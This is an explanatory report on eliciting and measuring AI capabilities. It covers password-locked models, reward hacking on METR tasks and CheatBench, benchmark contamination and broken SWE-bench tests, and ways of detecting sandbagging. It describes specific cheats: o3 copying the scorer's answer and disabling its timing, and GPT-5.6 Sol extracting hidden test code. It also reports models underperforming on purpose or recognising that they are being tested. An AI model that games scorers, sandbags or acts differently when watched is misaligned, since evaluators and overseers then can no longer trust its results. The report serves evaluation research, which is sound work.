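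Training a model on more demonstrations can make a passed test weaker evidence that the model had the ability before training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all models have a certain ability. After training on one demonstration, 90% of the models that had the ability pass the test, as do 5% of those that lacked it. A pass then raises the probability that a model had the ability from 50% to about 95%. After training on 10,000 demonstrations, 99% of the first group and 90% of the second pass, so a pass raises the probability only to about 52%.

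Greenblatt and colleagues make a similar distinction for prompts. In their terms, a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get it to give such answers. A prompt that asks the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary provides the ability. For fine-tuning, people have proposed three signs that training drew out an existing ability instead of adding a new one: the training took little data, the model also improved on tasks outside the training, and the same training did not improve a model known to lack the ability.

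#### Little data

A few demonstrations contain too little information to teach a model a whole skill. The answers to 300 four-option questions hold at most 600 bits, while an answer key for the roughly 3,100 MMLU questions that Greenblatt and colleagues kept for testing would need about 6,200. A model may also learn a little from the questions themselves, but it must have already had most of the knowledge it shows after training on them.

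How much fine-tuning data counts as a small amount depends on the task. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models on a single transcript per test, and on tic-tac-toe most of them then scored close to 100%, including models with no lock. The computer opponent always played the same moves, so one transcript taught the models everything they needed, since they could win every game by repeating the moves in it.

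Their results also show what happens when training goes past the target. The share of a hidden ability that a method recovers is

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}}{s_{\text{password}} - s_{\text{before}}}$$

where *s* is the score. A value of 1 means that the method reached the password score exactly. One of Taylor and colleagues' locked models, called Oak, gained 13 points from its password on a set of hacking puzzles and about 35 points from one demonstration, so *R* was about 2.7. The demonstration may have taught Oak something about using the tools. It may also have repaired damage from the training that installed the lock, since on another test Oak did 8 points worse than the original model even with the password. In either case, someone who took the 35 points as the size of the hidden ability would have nearly tripled it.

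#### Transfer to other tasks

If a model gets better at biology after training on code, the training has most likely released an ability the model already had, because coding exercises don't teach biology. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training locked models on one ability could release another, even when they had locked the two with different passwords. Cedar, another locked model in Taylor and colleagues' study, improved by 17 points on the hacking puzzles and 41 points on tic-tac-toe after training on one answer to a hard science question.

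A lack of transfer is much weaker evidence that a capability is absent. Oak was locked only on the hacking puzzles, and training it on a reasoning test did not improve its score on them, even though it had the ability to solve them. An evaluator who required transfer would have missed that ability.

Redwood Research notes that a developer might make the training tasks differ from the test tasks so that training elicits a capability without teaching it, but warns that a model might then underperform only on the test tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the others. If a model holds back only on collusion with other models, and collusion is among the test tasks, the training won't correct the underperformance. More overlap between the two sets would fix this, but the training would then teach the capability as well as elicit it.

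#### A model that lacks the ability

The third sign needs a control. If two models get the same training and only one improves much, the difference suggests that the training released a capability that model already had. Taylor and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as a trusted reference, and it gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks from one demonstration, even when the demonstration was a coding problem. Another unlocked model, Baobab, gained 10 points on the hard science questions, and the team trying to find the locked models wrongly flagged it as locked.

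The team wanted to know which models had a lock, so these results were false alarms for its purposes. But they are also evidence that training can draw out an existing ability. A single coding problem can hardly have taught Llama to reason, so the training probably released an ability that the ordinary prompt had missed. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the best test score, which would inflate every gain a little by chance.

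Llama was known to have no lock, but that doesn't show it lacked the ability. Showing that a model lacks an ability is very hard, so this kind of control assumes an answer to the question it is meant to settle. A smaller model may be more likely to lack the ability, but it may also learn more slowly. In that case, training could teach the larger model the ability and appear only to release one it already had. For factual knowledge, a cleaner option is to train the model on some invented facts and test it on others. The model can't already know the facts in the test, so any improvement comes from better guessing or from learning the test's format.

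Of the three signs, transfer to unrelated tasks seems the most convincing when it appears. Success with a small amount of data is good evidence if the test can't be passed by copying the demonstration. The control is useful mainly for estimating how large a gain to expect when there is no lock.

### Two purposes of elicitation

How much the distinction matters depends on the purpose of the test. Redwood Research separates elicitation that bounds what people could get out of a model from elicitation that bounds what the model might do on its own if something in its deployment triggers it. With a password-locked model, for example, people without the password might still extract the locked ability by prompting or training, or the password might appear in ordinary use without anyone trying to extract the ability.

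For the first purpose, the evaluator needs to match the access and skill of the people in question. UK AISI notes that malicious actors differ in their technical ability, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of dangerous tasks with careful prompting and 60% after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. If anyone can download the weights, 60% is the relevant figure, even if the model learned the extra skill entirely from fine-tuning, because an attacker could fine-tune it the same way. If users can only type into a chat window, 20% is closer to what they could achieve.

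For the second purpose, nobody is going to train the model on dangerous tasks after release, so anything it learned from the evaluator's fine-tuning makes it look more dangerous than it is. A cautious developer may accept this, arguing that the fine-tuned score is at least an upper bound. Whether it is one depends partly on the demonstrations. Redwood Research observes that AI agents on one set of research tasks checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to imitate the humans would check its score less often, and might do worse than one that followed its own strategy.

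### When an evaluator can stop

Evaluators can always try another prompt, so a protocol has to define how much effort is enough. METR (2024) proposed an explicit rule in which the evaluator starts with basic fine-tuning and a good harness, runs the model on a set of practice tasks, and sorts its failures by how easily they could be fixed.

METR calls a failure spurious if a small fix would remove it on nearly all tasks. Examples include refusals, bugs in the harness and a habit of submitting answers unchecked when plenty of tokens remain. A real failure, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. A failure is a tradeoff if fixing it would hurt performance on other tasks, as when a model runs out of tokens because it checks every step but would do worse elsewhere if told to check less.

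The evaluator may stop improving the set-up after fixing or working around all the spurious failures on the practice tasks, and after working on either every major type of failure or, if new types keep appearing, the five most important. The evaluator then runs the real test. The evaluator must still correct any spurious failures in that test, either by repairing and rerunning the task or by counting it as a success. All other failures still count as failures.

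At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically and don't expect another team to do much better. METR suggests checking this later by letting another team try. It also suggests running the procedure on a password-locked model, which would show whether the evaluators can find an ability the model is known to have.

The clause about five types of failure is an obvious weakness in the rule, because it lets the evaluator stop while new types are still appearing, which is when the model could probably still improve. METR presents this as a compromise. It wanted to estimate what moderate effort could achieve without putting in all of that effort, and in its *Autonomy evals guide* it hoped that a small, experienced team could finish within a month. METR also admitted that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations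 informed guesses. Even so, NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, still refers readers to METR's example protocol for testing agents.

METR's own practice is now lighter. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff use a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness and make any changes needed to remove spurious failures. They then run each test task six times and check for reward hacking and for runs that needed a larger token budget. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR describes no equivalent of the five-failure rule there, so staff judge when to stop. Their choices can affect the results, since METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in METR's old testing software than in the new.

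UK AISI's protocol is a checklist for researchers that covers setting a baseline, running a pilot study, keeping training data out of the test, and reporting both successful and failed attempts. The closest it comes to a stopping rule is an instruction to fix egregious failures and exhaust the prompting techniques that could improve performance. No one can try every such technique, so in practice researchers stop when they run out of ideas or time. If they report their failed attempts, readers can at least see how far they got and whether their last few attempts were still raising the score.

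## When success does not show the capability

Elicitation can raise a model's score, but the score is evidence of a capability only if the model earned it by doing the task. Suppose a test asks for the medians of 100 lists of numbers, and a grader marks all of a model's answers right. The model may have opened the file of expected answers. This is reward hacking, which means earning credit through a flaw in the task or scorer instead of doing the intended work. The lists and their medians may also have been in the model's training data, which is called contamination. If every list happens to be in order already, the model may have taken the middle entry without sorting, a shortcut that would fail on other lists. The grader may also be faulty. If it accepts any reply that contains the right number, a model can pass by copying out an odd-length list, which always contains its own median.

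No single check catches all four problems. A log of the model's actions would show that it opened the file. Memorised answers would not help with new lists, but the tester also has to shuffle those lists, because a model that doesn't sort would still pass if they were already in order. Someone has to read the replies to find out whether the grader is too lenient.

### Reward hacking

IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* explains that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour raises a model's score in training, which can include looking for a hidden answer key. Because a model gets no reward for its score on an evaluation, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) treats cheating on evaluations as a sign of what the model learned in training.

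METR's examples come mostly from OpenAI's o3. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's code searched the running scorer for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned it. The code also switched off a function the scorer needed for timing, so the program appeared to take almost no time. On another task, o3 redefined "equal" so that any comparison with the correct answer came out true.

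o3 hacked 0.7% of its runs on one set of tasks, called HCAST, and did so more than 43 times as often on another, RE-Bench. METR suggests that this was because the model could read the scoring code on RE-Bench, but those tasks may also have been harder, and the harnesses differed.

METR looked for hacks by reading runs with implausibly high scores and by having another model flag suspicious transcripts for people to review. On one set of runs by an older Claude model, the first method found three hacks and the second found four, with two in common. If each method misses hacks independently of the other, the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found between them. This estimate is rough because the counts are so small, and the true total may well be higher because a subtle hack could easily escape both methods.

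Evaluators can also deliberately give a model a chance to cheat. CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, leaves something such as a solved answer where the model can find it and records whether the model uses it. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports cheating rates from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for xAI's Grok 4.6, and IT Brew later reported 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from 0.8% to 62.8% in a different set of tests by the security company Gray Swan. These rates measure how often models cheat in situations that invite it, so an evaluator can't use them to correct a score from an ordinary test.

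### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The way evaluators count hacked runs can matter more than anything else in a measurement. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it predicts that a system will succeed half the time. Length here means the time a human expert needs, and the system itself is usually several times faster. METR fits a curve like this one to the results:

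$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) also gives the results under two other rules.

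| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

An invented example shows how the same runs can produce such different results. Suppose a model makes 100 runs at tasks that take an expert 16 hours. It solves 40 honestly, fails 30 honestly and cheats in the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (40 out of 70) if the cheating runs are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With β fixed at 0.6, the formula gives horizons of about 8, 26 and 66 hours. They differ this much because the curve is fairly flat, so a moderate change in the success rate moves the horizon a long way.

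The 11.3-hour estimate matters to a customer who would reject hacked work, because it reflects how often the system delivers an acceptable solution when it chooses its own method. But it mixes capability with propensity, since some of the runs in which the model cheated might have ended in honest solutions if the loophole had been closed.

Discarding the cheating runs is closer to measuring capability, since it measures how well the model does when it attempts the intended task. Harding and Sharadin's protocol removes outputs for the same reason. The result is reliable only if the remaining runs are typical. A model may cheat mostly when a task is hard to solve honestly, in which case the remaining runs are the easier ones and 71 hours is too high. METR had no runs left for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more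 than five years of full-time work.

Counting the cheating runs as successes gives the same horizon as relying on the automatic scorer alone. That horizon would match what the model can do without cheating only if the model would have succeeded anyway in every run where it cheated.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Its task suite at the time gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. Two of the estimates are far above that limit, and the interval for the third crosses it. Any cheating attempts that the reviewers missed still count as successes, so even 11.3 hours is not a guaranteed lower bound. METR also believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

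METR had to rely instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and would not enable fully automated AI research. This evidence is weaker than a measurement would have been, because the scores came from the model's developer and the trend can't show whether a particular model departs from it.

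METR had faced a smaller version of this problem with GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports that the first estimate was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original plot. At that rate, the correction removed between four and five months of apparent progress, and the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours amounts to about a year and a half.

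*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an updated plot that METR released in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, the plot adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks help with the 16-hour limit, but evaluators still have to decide how to count a run in which the model cheated.

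### Shortcuts that fit the test items

A model can also pass a test because its method happens to work on the test's items, even if it broke no rule and had not seen the answers. Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability excludes this kind of coincidental success. In Taylor and colleagues' tic-tac-toe test, for example, a model could win by repeating one sequence of moves. Every win was legitimate, but an opponent that varied its moves would expose the shortcut.

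The same thing can happen with a whole suite of tasks. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could have raised a model's time horizon on METR's older suite by training it on cybersecurity contests. By the post's count, only six tasks took people between two and four hours, and most of those were cybersecurity contests. A model trained that way would be better at the contests, but its longer horizon would suggest a general improvement in software work.

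METR's current suite has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take people eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026). The larger suite makes the shortcut harder but does not rule it out. The direct check is to report results separately for each kind of task and see whether the gain appears in all of them. METR has found similar growth in time horizons in other domains, but their lengths differ widely.

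### Training exposure on SWE-bench Verified

Contamination is a particular risk for benchmarks built from public material. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The model gets the code and a description of the bug, and hidden tests check its fix. The original fixes are also public, so they may have been in the model's training data.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for whether models had memorized the benchmark's problems or their fixes. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each problem and its official fix, and let it question three other models for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or fixes. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix exactly from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a fix when given only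 the problem's ID number.

The questioner in this method knows the answer and may give it away, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest examples for such leaks, and people then reviewed them. The method can show that a model was exposed to particular problems, but not how many points the exposure added. A model that can't recite a repair may still have learned something useful from it. To estimate the inflation, an evaluator could compare scores on the public problems with scores on new, equally difficult ones that the model can't have seen.

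### Tests that mark the wrong answers right

Exposure to test problems during training inflates scores, while flawed tests can lower or raise them. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems, which it chose because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, and most of these flaws made the tests reject correct work. One set of tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Another problem's description covered one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests checked for fixes to three.

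The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems, which were the hard ones. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass those honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, which is above the best published score at the time, 80.9%.

These two faults do not cancel out, because a model that has memorized the original repair may also have memorized the names that the tests require. It can then pass a flawed problem that an equally good programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required an option called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning trace included the fact that this option was added around that version of the software. Passing a flawed problem can therefore be a sign of contamination. Contamination also distorts rankings, because a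 model with more exposure gains most on the problems with the least fair tests.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. Many had tests that were too strict, as before, but others had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. This second problem was the label the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

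The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score came from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be deserved, since a model can correctly guess what an unclear prompt means. An evaluator can't tell how many from the audit alone and would have to read the repairs that passed.

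Automatic tests may be too generous even when they have no obvious fault. METR found that AI agents perform substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. Human grading is slow, but some work can't be graded any other way. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

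### What cheating demonstrates

Some hacks take considerable skill. To cheat on the graphics task, o3 had to find an answer inside another running program and interfere with the timing without causing a crash. That is good evidence that it can find and exploit flaws in Python programs, but not that it can write fast code for a graphics chip. Much the same trick would have worked if the tester had asked for a different calculation, because o3's code only looked up whatever the scorer had calculated. By Harding and Sharadin's test, the output was directed at the scorer rather than the task.

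The same transcript may still contain evidence about the intended task. Comments in o3's code describe a real graphics program that runs when there is no answer to copy. An evaluator could remove the code that copies the answer and time that program.

Other hacks take hardly any skill. In a CheatBench run that Infobae describes, a Claude Opus model failed seven times to design a protein and then found a file of another agent's designs. It wrote that it shouldn't look at them, then immediately read the file. Reading a file takes one command, so the run is much stronger evidence of the model's propensity to cheat than of any ability. The seven failures are weak evidence that it couldn't design the protein.

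This difference between hacks is also why the 270-hour time horizon doesn't measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to cheat. The time horizon is based on how long people need for the intended task. Suppose a program takes an expert 40 hours to write but only 20 minutes to steal. Counting the theft as a success would credit the model with completing a 40-hour task. To measure hacking ability on the same scale, evaluators would have to time experts looking for the same flaws.

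In a cybersecurity test, hacking the scoring system may require an ability close to the one the test is meant to measure. If a model is supposed to break into a server but breaks into the scoring machine instead, it has still shown that it can break into a computer, though perhaps an easier one. METR notes that models might treat such tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

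It also matters whether the model understood the rules. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics task matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain that hack. On another task, which allowed only a few operations, models often got high scores by using forbidden ones. METR couldn't tell whether they were cheating or had forgotten the instruction. If they had forgotten, they got high scores despite failing to follow instructions, which is a weakness in capability.

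A hacked run doesn't show whether the model could have done the work honestly. The most direct test is to repair the flaw it exploited and run the task again. If the score holds up and the transcripts show no new hack, the model could do the task all along. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may have spent the run looking for another flaw. Telling the model not to cheat is easier than repairing the flaw but less dependable. When METR tried this with o3 on one task, it made almost no difference, and the model still planned to hack in most runs. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes be effective.

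## When failure does not show that the capability is missing

A model can also fail at something it is able to do, often for non-strategic reasons. Suppose a model scores 45 on 100 chemistry questions, and the transcripts show that it refused 40 and answered 15 wrongly. It was right on 75% of the questions it attempted, but reporting 75% would also be a mistake, since it may have refused the hardest questions. The run shows only that the score without refusals would have been between 45 and 85. OpenAI recommends reporting how many samples were compromised by refusals, which lets readers work out this range.

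Correct answers that the parser rejects are easy to miss because they look like failed attempts. The tester can easily check for this by marking the stored replies again, without rerunning the model.

Output limits are harder to deal with, since the missing text was never written. If a reply stops mid-sentence at exactly the maximum length, the limit is the obvious cause. But a model may also shorten its answer to fit the limit, and the result then looks like a complete but wrong answer. Other failures come from tasks that no model could solve, for example because a file is missing.

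### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A well-known dispute in 2025 concerned both output limits and unsolvable tasks. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list.

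On all four puzzles, the models did well on small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size they began to write shorter reasoning traces, although they had tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. The Apple team took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' ability to reason.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the longest solutions exceeded the output limit, and that models sometimes wrote that they were stopping early for this reason. If a move takes about ten tokens, the solution for fifteen disks needs about 330,000, far more than the 64,000 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use. But ten disks need only about 10,000, and Claude failed there too, typically making its first illegal move around move 100. The output limit therefore explains the failures on the largest puzzles, but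 not why failures began at smaller sizes.

The scoring rule may explain more. This was exact-match scoring on a very long answer, so one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. A model with an independent 99.9% chance of getting each move right would solve five disks 97% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and fifteen disks almost never. Its accuracy would collapse even though its skill at choosing a move stayed the same.

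Lawsen's other objection concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the Apple team included such puzzles and counted the failures. A model that correctly replied that the puzzle was impossible would have got the same mark as one that could not begin. This objection doesn't explain all the failures either, because Claude also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

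Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen disks. They mostly succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have recalled it. Their success is good evidence that they could state the method, which is enough for a user who can run the program. The program provides no evidence that they could carry out thousands of steps without a mistake, which is a different capability.

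In a later replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that no single reply had to be long. The models still began to fail at around eight disks, but they succeeded on solvable River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs. Lawsen was therefore right about the unsolvable puzzles and only partly right about output length. The Apple team had found a real weakness in these models, which newer ones have since replaced, but it was narrower than a general inability to reason.

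### Models told or trained to underperform

Unlike these failures, sandbagging depends on what a model stands to gain or lose from its score. A sandbagging model underperforms when a good result would conflict with some objective. Its wrong answers look like those from any other failure, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an overseer who sees only a model's actions would struggle to tell whether poor performance was intentional. The European Union's code of practice requires elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging, according to Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

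In the best-known experiments, van der Weij and colleagues (*AI Sandbagging*, 2024) instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge. The models did so while still performing well on general questions, so their results looked like those of a safe model that had never learned the dangerous material. A tester looking for suspiciously bad scores on everything would have missed them. The team also put password locks on smaller models, and found that models could aim for a chosen score.

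Tice and colleagues (2024) proposed a test that doesn't rely on the model's cooperation. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, they added small random changes to the weights and ran the evaluation again. Such changes normally make a model perform worse, but they sometimes made a sandbagging model perform better.

To see why, suppose two models each score 30 out of 100 (the figures are invented). The first can do no better, and the second could score 80 but holds back. Noise removes a tenth of each model's correct answers and also stops the second model from holding back on half the questions. The first model's score drops to 27, while the second's rises to about 50, because 0.9 × (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 80) = 49.5. The test works if the noise disrupts the underperformance more than it damages the ability.

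Adding random noise to a model's weights doesn't always reveal a hidden capability. In Niyigaba and colleagues' later comparison of elicitation methods, random noise left every locked version of Mistral at 16% or below. A rise in the score is informative, because a model that isn't hiding a capability is unlikely to improve when its weights are disturbed, but the lack of a rise is very weak evidence that the capability is missing. The tester also needs access to the weights.

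### An auditing game

Real evaluators don't know in advance which models are holding back. Taylor and colleagues recreated this uncertainty in a game between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models and a set of tests. Two of the models had a password lock on at least one test, and the password had to raise the score by at least ten percentage points. The other three had no lock, and none could score more than five points below the model it came from. But the red team could give any model odd habits, such as switching languages or using double negatives.

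The blue team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had trained any of them. To win, it had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to each model that was sandbagging and at most 50% to each model that wasn't. It also had to support every claim of sandbagging with evidence that a referee found clear.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and train probes for deception on the models' activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three honest ones. Declaring all five honest would have classified three correctly. The odd habits had made the honest models' transcripts look suspicious. The probes detected one sandbagging model on many of the tests, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the team couldn't tell which of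 the probes' signals to trust.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 worked answers from a stronger model. A single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, which exposed the one the team had missed. But the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because honest models such as Baobab also improved.

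Taylor and colleagues recommend such training as a short-term measure. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do can use the higher score, whether or not the model was sandbagging. But deciding whether to trust the model requires knowing why its score rose, and the game produced no reliable way to find out.

The results come from ten models, including those in an easier trial game, and one blue team, so they don't provide a detection rate. In the trial game, reading transcripts and trying prompts mostly worked, though the team missed one sandbagging model. Models that underperform for their own reasons, without a password lock, could be easier to detect because their reasoning traces might mention the plan.

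### Scoring worse than a guesser

Clinical psychologists face a similar problem with patients who may be faking memory loss. One test they use is forced-choice, meaning the patient has to pick an answer to every question. Someone who remembers nothing can only guess, and will score at about chance. Someone who scores much lower than that must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them, so a very low score is evidence of knowledge.

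On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser gets 25 right on average. The probability of getting 12 or fewer right is

$$P(X \le 12) = \sum_{k=0}^{12} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.25^k\, 0.75^{100-k} \approx 0.001$$

or about one in 1,000. By comparison, a guesser scores 20 or lower about 15% of the time, so a score of 20 is no cause for suspicion. A tester who runs many tests also has to allow for luck. Among 50 guessing models, the chance that at least one scores 12 or lower is about 5%.

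The test misses most ways of underperforming because it detects only models that avoid nearly every answer they know. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of the 100 questions and guesses the rest. It scores about 70 if it answers honestly and about 10 if it avoids all the answers it knows. But if it avoids only 45 of them, it gets the other 15 right along with about 10 lucky guesses, for a score of about 25, which is what a model that knew none of the answers would get by guessing.

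A model with no knowledge can also get a low score. If option A is correct on only 10 of the questions, a model that always picks A will score 10. The calculation assumes that each answer has a one-in-four chance of being right, which the tester can ensure by shuffling each question's options.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the method on three small language models. The models answered 2,000 questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each question had ten options, so a guesser would score 10%. When instructed to underperform deliberately, none of the models scored below chance in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

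Two of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction. Llama 3 8B followed it, but by favouring certain positions in the list rather than avoiding the right answers. It chose option E 32% of the time and option F 26%. On physics questions where E was correct, it scored 33 points higher than when it was trying to do well.

When Cacioli asked the models to pick the least likely answer, Qwen's economics score dropped from 54.6% under normal instructions to 2.4%. Phi's score also fell far below chance. Both models could therefore avoid right answers, but they didn't do so when simply told to underperform. A test that looks for avoidance of right answers will miss a model that lowers its score in some cruder way.

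To test whether the preference for E came from the way the questions were written, Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, repeated the experiment with the options moved to different positions. Llama chose E for 51% of the questions in the original order and 50% after the change. It got 72% right when E was correct and 4% right when A was. If every correct answer had been A, Llama would have scored below chance and appeared to be avoiding the right answers, even though it was mostly choosing by position.

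The evidence is less clear for individual questions. Cacioli had decided beforehand that Llama would have to choose the same letter before and after the change in more than half the cases, but it did so in only 37%. The preference was also much stronger than in the first experiment, although the model and the questions were the same. A sudden clustering of answers on a few letters is still a warning sign that is easy to check for. But only one model showed it, other stressful prompts might cause it too, and a more capable model might not show it.

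### Correct answers when success has a cost

Apollo Research tests for sandbagging by giving a model a reason to fail. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model learned that a high score might lead its developers to remove the tested ability or block the model's release. If a model scores lower with such an incentive than without it, it can evidently do better than the lower score suggests.

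Some earlier models did worse. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* also lists evidence of sandbagging in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 was its first model to show no sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, on any of Apollo's tests that give a model a reason to score low. It answered every question correctly on two versions of one test, with or without the incentive. On another, it scored 99.6% when it had a reason to stay below 50%. But in 52% of the samples with the incentive on that second test, its reasoning trace showed at least moderate signs that it recognised it was being tested for alignment, compared with 0% without the incentive. In some traces, the model even identified it as a test for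 sandbagging or deception.

The simplest explanation for the 0% is that the incentive made the test recognisable. Prompts rarely link high scores to unwelcome consequences, and GPT-5.5 may have learned about such tests from published research. This is a problem for the whole method, because it cannot test for sandbagging without such an incentive.

The awareness that the model voiced can't explain the whole result, though. Only 0.4% of the answers were wrong. Even if all of those errors came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the model was still right in more than 99% of those samples. Awareness could explain the high score there too only if the model recognised the test without mentioning it, which the trace can't rule out.

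The result is evidence that GPT-5.5 could answer these questions and that this incentive didn't stop it. It is much weaker evidence that the model did its best on other tests where it scored low. In the same document, for example, OpenAI reports that none of the three models it compared scored above 5.8% on 20 research problems from its own work. A model might answer easy questions correctly when it suspects a test of its honesty, and still hold back on a hard task that it takes to be real. Nothing suggests that GPT-5.5 did this, but Apollo didn't test for it.

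*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives some evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In the experiments it describes, covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed this awareness and less common when they added it. If sandbagging responds the same way, a test that the model recognises will make sandbagging look rarer than it is.

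Later results are no easier to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy didn't drop when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer wrongly. The model voiced awareness of being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautions that it may be less aware of being tested or may just show it less. On one of the sandbagging tests, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. A model that mistakes the purpose of a test may adjust its behaviour to suit the wrong purpose, so its answers can be misleading even when it isn't trying to hide an ability.

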